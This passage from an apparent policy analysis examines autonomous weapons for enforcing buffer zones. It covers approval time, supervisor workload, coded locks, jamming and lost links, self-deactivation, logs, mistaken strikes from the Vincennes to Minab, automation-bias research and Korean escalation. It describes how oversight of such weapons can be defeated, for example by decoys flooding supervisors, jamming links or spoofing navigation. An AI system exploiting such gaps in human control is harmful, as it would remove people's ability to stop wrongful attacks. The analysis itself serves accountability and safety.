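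Limits also go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Under the directive, a "particular formation" counts as a target that a person has selected, but it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. At 5 metres per second a tank covers 6 kilometres in 20 minutes, so each could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square kilometres, perhaps among other vehicles. A five-minute limit would shrink the circle to about 7 square kilometres.

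The area limit works only if the weapon determines its position correctly. Someone who feeds it false satellite-navigation signals can move the boundary without touching the weapon.

### Time to approve an attack

Requiring a person's approval prevents attacks that no one has considered. It fails when the person knows too little, as may have happened at Minab, or has too little time. The time available is at most the distance at which the sensors detect an intruder divided by the intruder's speed.

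| Intruder | Speed | Distance to cover | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.5 m/s | 2 km | 22 minutes |
| Vehicle on rough ground | 5 m/s | 2 km | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Drone | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 seconds |
| Drone detected late | 50 m/s | 1 km | 20 seconds |

The southern half of the Korean zone is about 2 kilometres deep, so the first row corresponds roughly to a walk from the demarcation line to the southern edge. In 22 minutes an operator can study the person through a camera, broadcast a warning, call a superior and send a patrol. A slow chain of command can still use up all that time. In May 2020 South Korean troops fired back 32 minutes after the North Korean bullets hit, or about 22 minutes not counting the delay caused by the broken gun.

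The walker also has to be detectable from the start. The seismic sensors in the Sinai could detect a person at 50 metres at most, a 33-second walk, so such sensors have to be placed well forward of whatever they protect.

Drones leave much less time. Suppose the defenders of a camp detect one 5 kilometres away and want to hit it no closer than 1 kilometre. At 50 metres per second, the drone reaches that point after 80 seconds. An interceptor flying at the same speed needs 20 seconds to get there from the camp, so the defenders have one minute to identify the drone, decide and launch. If the interceptor misses, they have no time for another attempt at that distance.

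Enforcers guarding a line against people on foot often have time to get a person's approval before firing, but they may not have time when defending themselves. They could allow automatic fire only against small, fast objects in the air and require a person's approval to fire on anything on the ground. The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction when it exempts base defence from senior review.

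The distinction is easier to keep if the anti-drone gun physically cannot aim at the ground. Otherwise the distinction depends on a setting. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole attack by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. That requirement is a policy, and a commander who is losing people may want to change it. The directive partly allows for this by treating any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous, however its owners normally use it.

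The Pentagon is also shortening the checks on anti-drone weapons before they reach the troops. A September 2026 memo calls for lawyers to finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't change the rules for using the weapons.

### Supervision and its workload

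A supervisor with an abort button can stop an attack that is going wrong only if there is time to intervene. A drone that flies 2 kilometres to its target at 50 metres per second can be called back for most of the 40-second flight. A heavy machine-gun bullet covers a kilometre in about two seconds and cannot be called back, so an abort button on a gun is useful mainly if the software must wait before the first shot, for instance while it broadcasts a warning.

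The number of supervisors needed is the number of machines, times the alerts each produces per hour, times the hours it takes to handle each alert. If twenty machines each produce two alerts an hour, and each alert takes two minutes to handle, they need 20 × 2 × 2/60 = 1.33 supervisors, so two people on duty would seem to be enough.

But the formula gives only an average, and alerts come in bunches. If alerts arrive at random and handling times vary widely around two minutes, standard queueing theory implies that about 53 per cent of them have to wait when two supervisors are on duty. The average delay across all alerts is 96 seconds, nearly as long as the flight of the drone detected at 5 kilometres. A third supervisor reduces the share that wait to 18 per cent and the average delay to 13 seconds. Keeping three people on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes nine people, plus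 cover for leave and illness.

An attacker would choose when to arrive. Setting off all 20 machines at once, perhaps with cheap decoys, would give two supervisors 20 minutes of work. The enforcer then needs a rule for alerts that nobody has answered. If the machines hold their fire, an attacker can use decoys to get through the line, but if they fire after a delay, enough decoys will make them fire without a supervisor's decision.

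These calculations assume that the machines need no help between alerts and that supervisors who look at an alert judge it correctly. Neither assumption is safe. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a single strike by one first-person-view drone in Ukraine involves three to six people, including the pilot and the commander who approves the attack. The paper predicts that software will take over much of this work and argues that Directive 3000.09 should cover the programs that assign targets as well as the drones that hit them. If one program assigns targets to 20 guns, a single mistake in it could reach supervisors as 20 separate and plausible alerts.

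### Coded locks

A coded lock keeps a weapon from firing until someone enters the right code. It protects against thieves, mutinous soldiers and intruders at an unstaffed post, and it can enforce dual-key control if two governments each hold half of the code. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with such locks. The Department of Defense directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms in autonomous weapons but does not prescribe codes.

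Locks often fail because the people who hold the codes find them a nuisance. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set an unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid slowing a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. A lock also doesn't stop an authorized holder of the code from making a bad decision. If the code has to reach a remote gun by radio, an opponent can keep the gun locked by jamming the signal.

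### When the link is lost

Weapons commonly lose the link to their operators because of hills, distance, weather or broken parts, and in war both sides routinely jam each other. In arms control enforcement, the party under surveillance can also find out how the weapon behaves without a link and plan around it.

If the gun stops when its link is jammed, the violator can jam the link, move its forbidden weapons through the zone and then stop jamming. If the gun keeps operating, it is out of human control while the jamming lasts. The violator can exploit this too, by jamming the link when herders are near and blaming the enforcer for whatever follows. Senator Gallego raised a similar danger in June when he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons in order to make the United States lose its foreign bases and overflight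 rights (Office of Senator Gallego).

Most drones fall or drift off course when they lose the link to their operator, according to CSIS, but Just Security describes several that do not. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that crashes into its target, could keep pursuing a target the operator had already chosen. The Ukrainian drones that attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 could correct their flight after losing the signal. Russia's V2U can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

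A rule could let a weapon that loses its link finish an attack a person approved but not start a new one. This would limit the damage to attacks already under way when the link broke, but the supervisor could not abort them. The rule would also do little against a violator who jammed the link first and moved later.

The directive has no separate rule for a lost link. It lists jamming among the possible causes of failure and states that designers should reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level, which it says does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon could therefore keep operating without a link if it stayed within its time and area limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, such weapons are expected to be used where communications are poor or blocked.

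The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Read literally, this rules out an AI weapon that stops working whenever an adversary jams it. The White House wants such systems to be controllable too, but a system may not be able to meet both requirements under jamming.

### Partial answers to jamming

A gun that has lost its link could lock itself and switch to non-lethal measures such as lights, sirens and recorded warnings. These may turn back a herder, and they give a patrol time to arrive, but they will not stop a tank. Rubber bullets are a poor substitute because they can blind or kill. The directive exempts non-lethal weapons from senior approval only if they act against objects and use no projectiles or blows, so an unsupervised gun that fired rubber bullets at people would still need approval.

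The enforcer can also add spare links. A fixed gun can have a buried cable as well as a radio and a satellite connection. If each fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all three are down only 0.1 per cent of the time. But an opponent will try to make them fail together. Hamas, for example, attacked cameras, towers and radio links on the same morning. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one well-prepared attack takes out all three links, the chance of losing them all rises to about 5.1 per cent, and a fourth link would barely reduce it. For the camp's own anti-drone gun, at least, the operator can sit in a bunker a few metres away, connected by cable.

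For a line, the best backup is probably to send soldiers to look when the link fails. They could be stationed some way back. In the 22 minutes that a walker needs to cross 2 kilometres, a vehicle averaging 10 metres per second covers about 13 kilometres, or 10 kilometres if the soldiers take five minutes to set off. But using soldiers gives up part of the saving in troops that South Korea wants from its machines, and it puts people within reach of someone like Mladic.

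Finally, an agreement can make jamming itself a violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check on the other. Such a clause lets the enforcer respond to the jamming without first proving that anything forbidden crossed the line under its cover.

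When a machine loses its link, somebody must tell jamming from a fault. If each of 20 machines loses its link once a month for innocent reasons, there will be 240 lost links a year to explain. Radio receivers at two or more places can detect a jamming signal and roughly locate its source, but they cannot identify who ordered it. Smugglers or a faction opposed to the truce might have switched on the jammer. The accused party may also have been jamming for a good reason, as troops in Ukraine do when they protect themselves from drones. The agreement would have to specify which frequencies nobody may jam, and where. Because it is so easy to mistake the cause of a lost link or blame the wrong party, the penalty for jamming should not be automatic fire.

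For a line that mainly people and vehicles might cross, the most defensible arrangement is a gun that does not fire when it loses its link to a human operator, a patrol close enough to take over, and a clause that prohibits jamming. This would let some violators through. An enforcer that cannot accept that will be tempted to use a gun that keeps firing without a link, especially if the weapons it is trying to keep out are very dangerous.

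### Self-deactivation

A weapon that shuts itself down after a set time cannot keep operating once its mandate ends. This matters most when its owners cannot reach it, as with Stuxnet, which had a built-in stop date.

Rules for mines suggest how reliable the mechanism has to be. A 1996 international protocol allows no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to remain live after 30 days. With a second mechanism as backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Of 10,000 mines, 1,000 could therefore be live after a month and 10 after four months. A buffer zone would have far fewer than 10,000 guns, and inspectors could find them all, so a similar failure rate would do less harm.

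However, the violator can wait for the timer to run out. If a gun needs a new authorisation by radio every 24 hours, jamming the signal for a day disables it. A longer timer makes this harder but leaves the gun active for longer after its owners have lost contact or changed their minds. Soldiers can avoid the problem by renewing the authorisation by hand, but they have to visit the gun each time.

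### Logs

A log can show afterwards what the sensors detected, which rule the software applied, who approved the attack and whether the communications link was working, but it cannot stop the attack. The Department of Defense already requires technologies and data sources that its personnel can audit, and the Senate committee's text would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets.

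The simplest failure is losing the log. A drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys any records it has not already sent, and it cannot send them over a jammed link. The ten drones that Kokhanovskyy described sent back no video, so people had to guess from the wreckage. Even a complete log shows only how the software classified something. If the software classified a shepherd's stick as a rifle with 94 per cent confidence, the log would show why the weapon fired but not what the shepherd was carrying.

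It also matters who holds the records. In the Sinai, Egypt and Israel received the same report at the same moment, and a company owned by neither kept the recordings. An enforcer that holds the only copy of its gun's log can edit or withhold it, and the other side will assume that it has. Sending both sides a sealed copy as events happen would help, but it would also show a potential violator what the sensors miss. The enforcer might therefore prefer to leave the copies with a third party and open them only after an incident.

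## Mistaken engagements: how often, why, and what happens afterwards

Nearly everything a sensor detects along a guarded line is innocent. Of almost 290,000 alarms in the Sinai, only 90 led to a report of a violation. When the base rate, the share of observed events that are violations, is this low, even accurate software produces mostly false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose sensors detect people, vehicles and animals 10,000 times in a year, and 20 of those detections are violations. The software flags 95 per cent of the violations and 1 per cent of the other detections. That makes 19 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 16 per cent of the alarms are real.

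A person who checks each alarm before anyone fires can improve on this, but how much depends on the person. Both reviewers in the table wrongly reject 5 per cent of the true alarms.

| Who checks the alarms | Violations attacked | Innocent targets attacked | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| A reviewer who rejects half of the false alarms | 18 | 50 | 27% |
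| A reviewer who rejects 90% of the false alarms | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Even the better reviewer approves ten mistaken attacks a year. If the base rate were about 3 in 10,000, as in the Sinai, only 22 per cent of the attacks that reviewer approved would be correct.

Better software prevents more mistaken attacks than a better reviewer does. If the software flagged one innocent event in 1,000 instead of one in 100, even the reviewer who rejects half the false alarms would approve only five mistaken attacks.

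During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, engaged nine Iraqi missiles and mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so the Patriots shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but two of the eleven targets they engaged were friendly.

### Soldiers with axes

An alarm can detect something correctly and still mislead. Bosack warns that in the Korean zone, what looks like a gunman on a thermal camera may be a soldier with an axe, and someone crossing the line may be a defector.

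In June 2024, about 20 North Korean soldiers, most of them carrying pickaxes and other tools, crossed the demarcation line. They went back after South Korean troops broadcast a warning and fired warning shots. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the North Koreans had probably lost their way in the undergrowth. In August, a North Korean sergeant walked across near the east coast, and South Korean soldiers who had been watching him led him to safety.

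Software could have correctly classified everyone as a North Korean soldier south of the line, and this would not have helped in deciding whether to shoot. The workmen turned back when warned, which distinguished them from attackers. A warning would not have done this for the sergeant, since defectors and attackers both have every reason to keep walking. A gun set to fire on anyone who ignores a warning would therefore be especially dangerous to defectors.

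### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby Iranian airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the equipment had worked. It concluded that stress had probably led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

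Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of one's own judgment. They write that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner, which slightly overstates its role. The system supplied the right height and code, but sailors decided what the aircraft was. Still, the crew would probably not have fired if it had trusted its screens more.

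### The helicopters over Iraq, 1994

The closest precedent for a mistaken attack in arms control enforcement is the shooting down of two American helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. The pilots who shot them down were enforcing a limit on where Iraq could fly its aircraft, and no autonomous weapon was involved.

Two F-15 fighters picked up two slow-moving Black Hawk helicopters on radar. The fighters' electronic query got no reliable reply, partly because the helicopters were transmitting a code meant for flights over Turkey. The pilots then flew past at high speed to identify them by sight. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that made them resemble Iraqi Hind helicopters. The lead pilot called them Hinds, his wingman did not contradict him, and each shot one down. All 26 people on board died, among them American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff.

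The crew of a radar aircraft, who were supposed to keep track of everyone in the zone, had been following the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighters. Air Force investigators blamed the pilots and the radar crew, and also found that commanders had never properly coordinated the Army's helicopter flights with the fighter patrols. Army helicopters flew in the zone regularly and Iraqi ones hardly ever did, so an unidentified helicopter was much more likely to be friendly.

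A person in the loop looked at the target, and a second person was available to check the identification. This did not prevent the mistake, because each took the other's silence as confirmation.

### The Patriots, 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery was working alone because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

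Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American Navy jet near Karbala and killed the pilot. The operators' screens had again shown an incoming missile that did not exist. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, which the organisation made easier by leaving the system on its automatic settings by default.

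The Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. A general instruction to trust the machine more would have made the Patriot accidents more likely, and an instruction to trust it less would have done the same for the Vincennes accident.

### The school in Minab, 2026

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, at a school in Minab, Iran. Nobody had to decide in a minute whether a missile was coming, but an outdated American record described the school's site as part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound, which it had once been.

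The newspaper's account rests on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described a series of missed chances. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, planners had to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first day. The Maven software let them do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.

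The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command ran the attack, and its team had gone from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the site. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

The role of AI is disputed. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) blame the people who supplied the old data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no published evidence shows that an AI system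 decided by itself to attack the school.

These accounts are compatible. People created the error and approved the strike, while the software probably spread the error faster and made some of them wrongly confident that someone or something had checked the target. Military Times also reports that Maven recognises objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. That figure matters for finding camouflaged tanks, but it probably explains little about Minab, where the target came from an old record.

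The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials said the investigation had been almost complete for several months. The Pentagon had still not released the findings in late November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

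Anyone who enforces arms control by bombing forbidden sites would face the same problem, because a list of suspect factories and depots that was accurate when inspectors left can be wrong five years later.

### A ship that American forces nearly boarded

Another mistake in the Iran war killed nobody but more closely resembled arms control enforcement. American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst had misidentified its cargo as components for nuclear weapons in an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. This account comes from a CNN story based on four anonymous sources, relayed in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that aircraft were already in the air when someone checked the intelligence.

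The check barely worked. Stopping a ship takes hours, which gave people time to reread the report. They would not have had that time if a machine had acted on the report immediately.

### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The Patriot crews made errors of commission. If the officials' account of Minab is right, the staff who waited for Maven to flag stale data made an error of omission.

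Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to see how advice changes people's minds. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from details such as wing and tail shape. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and partly hidden features. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

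People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They switched about 1.7 percentage points more often when the advice came from an AI described as thoroughly tested than from one described as still in testing. Their knowledge and experience of AI mattered more. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people overconfident in it.

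The experiment is weaker evidence of bias than its size suggests. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is good, and the main measure did not separate good advice from bad. Participants also had little reason to trust their own answers, because they got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right and guessing would have given them 50.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they counted mistakes in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials examined, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimates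 were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials. The cadets' training may explain why they resisted bad advice better, but the study cannot show this, because the cadets were volunteers who earned a small course credit and the public had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The study also could not detect errors of omission, which may have mattered most at Minab.

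Other experiments are less reassuring. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, under uncertainty. A robot adviser disagreed with them at random, yet they reversed their judgment in most of these cases, and their accuracy fell. The results probably differ because the West Point cadets could check the pictures against a guide, while participants in the robot experiments could rely only on their memory of a brief image.

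To reject 90 per cent of false alarms, as in the arithmetic above, a reviewer would therefore need a clear picture and time to study it, as well as training. Enforcers could also ask reviewers to write down what they see before the software shows its answer, and could mix in events known to be harmless to test whether reviewers are still looking or have begun to approve everything.

Reports from Gaza show how hard it is for outsiders to study human review of targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target suggested by a program called Lavender. The Israeli army denied this and called the program a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the claim about review time was probably wrong, and that the real issue was how much error commanders were willing to accept.

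A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. As the software improves, then, reviewers are likely to catch fewer of its remaining mistakes. But if most alarms are false, operators may start to dismiss them all.

### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes than soldiers

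The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that armed machines could spare more civilians than soldiers do. A machine can let the other side shoot first, whereas a soldier who waits to be sure may die. It is also free of fear, anger, fatigue and the human tendency to see what one expects. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted to unnecessarily damaging property or hitting civilians. The survey is evidence of misconduct under stress, but it does not measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person.

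The Vincennes case supports Arkin's argument, since frightened people misread a correct display. The Patriot cases count against it, because the first error in the Tornado case came from the software. Unlike one soldier's panic, which affects a single encounter, a software fault can affect every gun that runs the software.

Comparing autonomous guns with frightened soldiers also sets too low a standard. Remote weapon stations already remove much of the fear by letting an operator work out of danger, in a bunker several kilometres away. An autonomous gun should have to do better than a remote operator with a good camera.

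To compare how often people and machines attack by mistake, researchers would need error rates for both in the same innocent encounters. Accident reports cannot supply these rates because they leave out encounters in which nobody fired. Researchers could collect the figures by running the software without a weapon while people make the decisions, and recording what it would have attacked. Investigators would then identify each person the software had assessed. The trial should include defectors, workmen and people trying to fool the sensors.

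A trial to measure error rates would have to be large. If software handles 3,000 innocent encounters without a mistake, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that machines err in 0.5 per cent of encounters and people in 1 per cent, they would need about 4,700 encounters for each. A busy line could produce that many in a year. But encounters with deer and patrol vehicles would reveal little about how the software would treat a defector, and the calculations assume that encounters are independent and typical.

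No army has published results of this kind for an armed machine at a boundary, so neither side can yet show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes.

### After a mistaken attack

A good response would begin by stopping the weapon involved and securing its records. The two sides would then investigate together. The enforcer would admit what it had done, pay the victims or their families, and change its rules. None of the four accidents led to all of these steps.

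| | Vincennes, 1988 | Helicopters, 1994 | Patriots, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Patrols went on | The no-fly zone stayed in force | Batteries stayed in use; the second accident came ten days after the first | The war went on |
| Records | Aegis recordings corrected the first official account | Investigators used the radar aircraft's recordings | Unclear | Not public |
| Inquiry | US Navy, then the UN's civil aviation agency | US Air Force | British and American | Pentagon, unpublished; UN investigators reported separately |
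| Admission | Same day, with wrong details | Same day | Soon after each accident | None in public by September |
| Compensation | $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families, in 1996 | $100,000 for each foreign victim's family | Unclear | None announced |
| Changes | The inquiry called for clearer displays of altitude | Closer coordination of helicopter and fighter flights | Advisers called for more control by operators | New checks in Maven |

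The Patriot cases show most clearly why stopping matters. The Army had good reason to keep its missile defences running because Iraq was firing missiles at its troops, but an enforcer guarding a buffer zone could usually tolerate switching its guns to remote control for a few days, until it knew whether the fault was in one gun or all of them.

In 1988 the records were valuable because they contradicted the US military's initial account. On the day of the attack, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told reporters that the aircraft had been descending and was outside the civilian air corridor. The Navy's own inquiry, published in August, showed that both statements were wrong.

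The attacker did not investigate jointly with the victims' country in any of these cases. Britain and the United States examined the Patriots separately, even though they were allies in 2003. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the attack. The United States paid $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. It expressed deep regret but accepted no legal liability, which is its usual practice in such payments.

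The United States has not admitted the facts of the Minab strike. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, but in July President Trump was still saying that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. Without an admission, the victims' country is left to draw its own conclusions, which is dangerous if it can retaliate.

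Palantir has since built new functions into Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, contains new material on limiting civilian harm, but NDTV reports that it is unclear whether any of it draws on the Iran war. Several targeting experts want software to compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps. Such a check might have caught the error at Minab, where the school had its own website.

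Reforms can also be undone. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, and the Pentagon responded by building up the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. By the time of the Minab strike, it had dismantled most of those teams.

The Cove, a website for professional discussion in the Australian Army, has published proposals that a unit could adopt without waiting for its government. One would require a second person to approve any AI-recommended strike above a set level of risk. Another would have the unit record the AI model, its stated confidence and the checks people made for each such strike. The proposals are untested and assume that the unit wants to learn from its mistakes.

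## Escalation between the enforcer and the state it polices

After a mistaken shot, the other side may wait for an inquiry or shoot back. Escalation is deliberate when a government means to intensify the conflict, as when the Bosnian Serbs took hostages after air strikes. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when a government did not intend the act, which resulted from a malfunction, human error or troops it did not fully control. It is inadvertent when the government intended the act but did not realise that it was crossing the other side's red line.

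A single chain of events can include both accidental and deliberate escalation. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain held back from bombing each other's cities. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes how this restraint ended in August 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain deliberately bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler began the Blitz.

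Better software reduces the risk that a gun will fire by accident because of a fault, but not the risk of inadvertent escalation when the gun works correctly. A gun that correctly hits a soldier south of a line may still cause such escalation if the soldier's government thinks the line runs farther south.

### From one shot to a wider fight

The side that is attacked has to find out who attacked it. After the mine explosions of 21 September 2026 in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, the UN Command took nine days to announce that North Korea had violated the armistice, and South Korea's military needed until 5 October to finish its own case. VOA's *Why a mine blast in Demilitarized Zone fuels tensions between the Koreas* reports that investigators measured positions by satellite, studied the spacing of the buried mines, and matched resin from the soldiers' wounds to North Korean mines.

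North Korea called the incident a "self-staged farce", according to The Korea Times' *UNC confirms armistice violation as military demands NK apology* (2026). The mines lay only about 10 metres south of the demarcation line, and about 200 of the line's 1,292 original markers remain identifiable. The two sides could therefore honestly disagree about where a mine lies, even if that is not what happened here.

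The UN Command could not determine whether North Korean soldiers had fired on purpose in May 2020, and intent is harder to judge when a machine fires. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that nobody can see a weapon's programming from outside. A government can blame the software for a deliberate attack, so its rival may not believe it when the software really was at fault.

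Leaders also feel pressure to respond. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. The pattern may be weaker during a truce, because restraint had already broken down in these wars.

The mine explosions of August 2015 in Korea suggest how pressure to escalate builds. Two South Korean soldiers were injured, and investigators concluded within days that the North had recently planted the mines, according to U.S. Forces Korea. South Korea resumed loudspeaker propaganda broadcasts across the border. On 20 August the two sides exchanged artillery fire, and the North put its front-line troops on a war footing. Senior officials then talked for much of four days. The North expressed regret for the soldiers' injuries, and the South stopped the broadcasts.

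Even when the shooting stops, each side may bring in more weapons. South Korea set up a Drone Operations Command in 2023, after North Korean drones flew over the South. In November 2026, days after Kim Jong Un attended a drone exhibition, it replaced the command with a Defense Drone Agency (Park, 2026, *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*).

### Drones over the Korean border

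Bosack lists North Korean drone flights into the South in 2014, 2017 and 2022. The 2014 and 2017 drones carried cameras and crashed, and South Korea learned of them mostly from the wreckage.

On 26 December 2022, South Korea detected five North Korean drones in flight. It sent up fighter jets and helicopters but failed to bring any of them down. It also sent surveillance aircraft north to photograph military installations, according to NDTV's *Both North Korea, South Korea Violated Border Treaty Last Year*.

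United Nations Command (2023) found that North and South Korea had both violated the armistice by flying drones across the Demilitarized Zone, but that South Korea's attempts to stop the North's drones over its own territory had complied with it. Ji (2023), in *South & North Korea breached armistice agreement by flying drones*, reports that South Korea rejected the first finding and called its flights self-defence. The UN Command's distinction, which depends on location, would suit an autonomous weapon because software can determine where an intruder is more easily than it can judge whether a response is proportionate.

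In October 2024 North Korea said that South Korean drones had dropped leaflets over Pyongyang three times, and it put artillery units near the border on alert. South Korea's defence ministry would neither confirm nor deny the flights, and the UN Command opened an investigation (NK News, *UN Command investigating North Korea’s claim of ROK drone incursion*). South Korean prosecutors later said the military had sent more than ten drones that October and November (JURIST, *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president*, 2026).

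In June 2026 a Seoul court found that former president Yoon Suk Yeol had meant the drone flights as deliberate escalation, to provoke North Korea into an armed act that could justify martial law at home. It sentenced him to 30 years in prison. Kim (2026), in *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, reports that his lawyers called the flights a response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons the North had sent south.

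On 4 December an appeals court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence to 23 years. AFP's *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights* (2026) reports that the court found insufficient evidence that the operation had harmed South Korea's military interests. Yoon's lawyers are appealing again. If the courts are right about his purpose, the plan failed because North Korea did not attack.

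The next case was harder to attribute. In January 2026 North Korea said it had brought down two South Korean drones near Kaesong, one that month and one the previous September. South Korea's military replied that it had not flown any drones on those dates and did not operate the models in the photographs. Seo (2026) reports in *How Pyongyang's claim of South Korean drone incursion threatens Lee's ambitions* that a man surnamed Oh then told an interviewer he had flown drones north three times to measure pollution near a uranium plant.

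The account of a lone civilian was also wrong. Investigators found that an intelligence service employee and two serving officers had been involved, according to SGGP's *Tổng thống Hàn Quốc lấy làm tiếc về UAV xâm nhập*. The government denied authorising the flights. Seoul's first denial of any official role was therefore incorrect, although North Korea was also mistaken if it thought Seoul had ordered them.

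Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, said in February that her country would not care whether an individual or a civilian group had flown a drone. Its response to another flight would "go beyond proportionality", according to Anews' *N.Korea praises S.Korea ‘regret’ over alleged drone flights in rare gesture* (2026). A civilian's drone flight could therefore lead to an exchange of fire between the two countries' armies.

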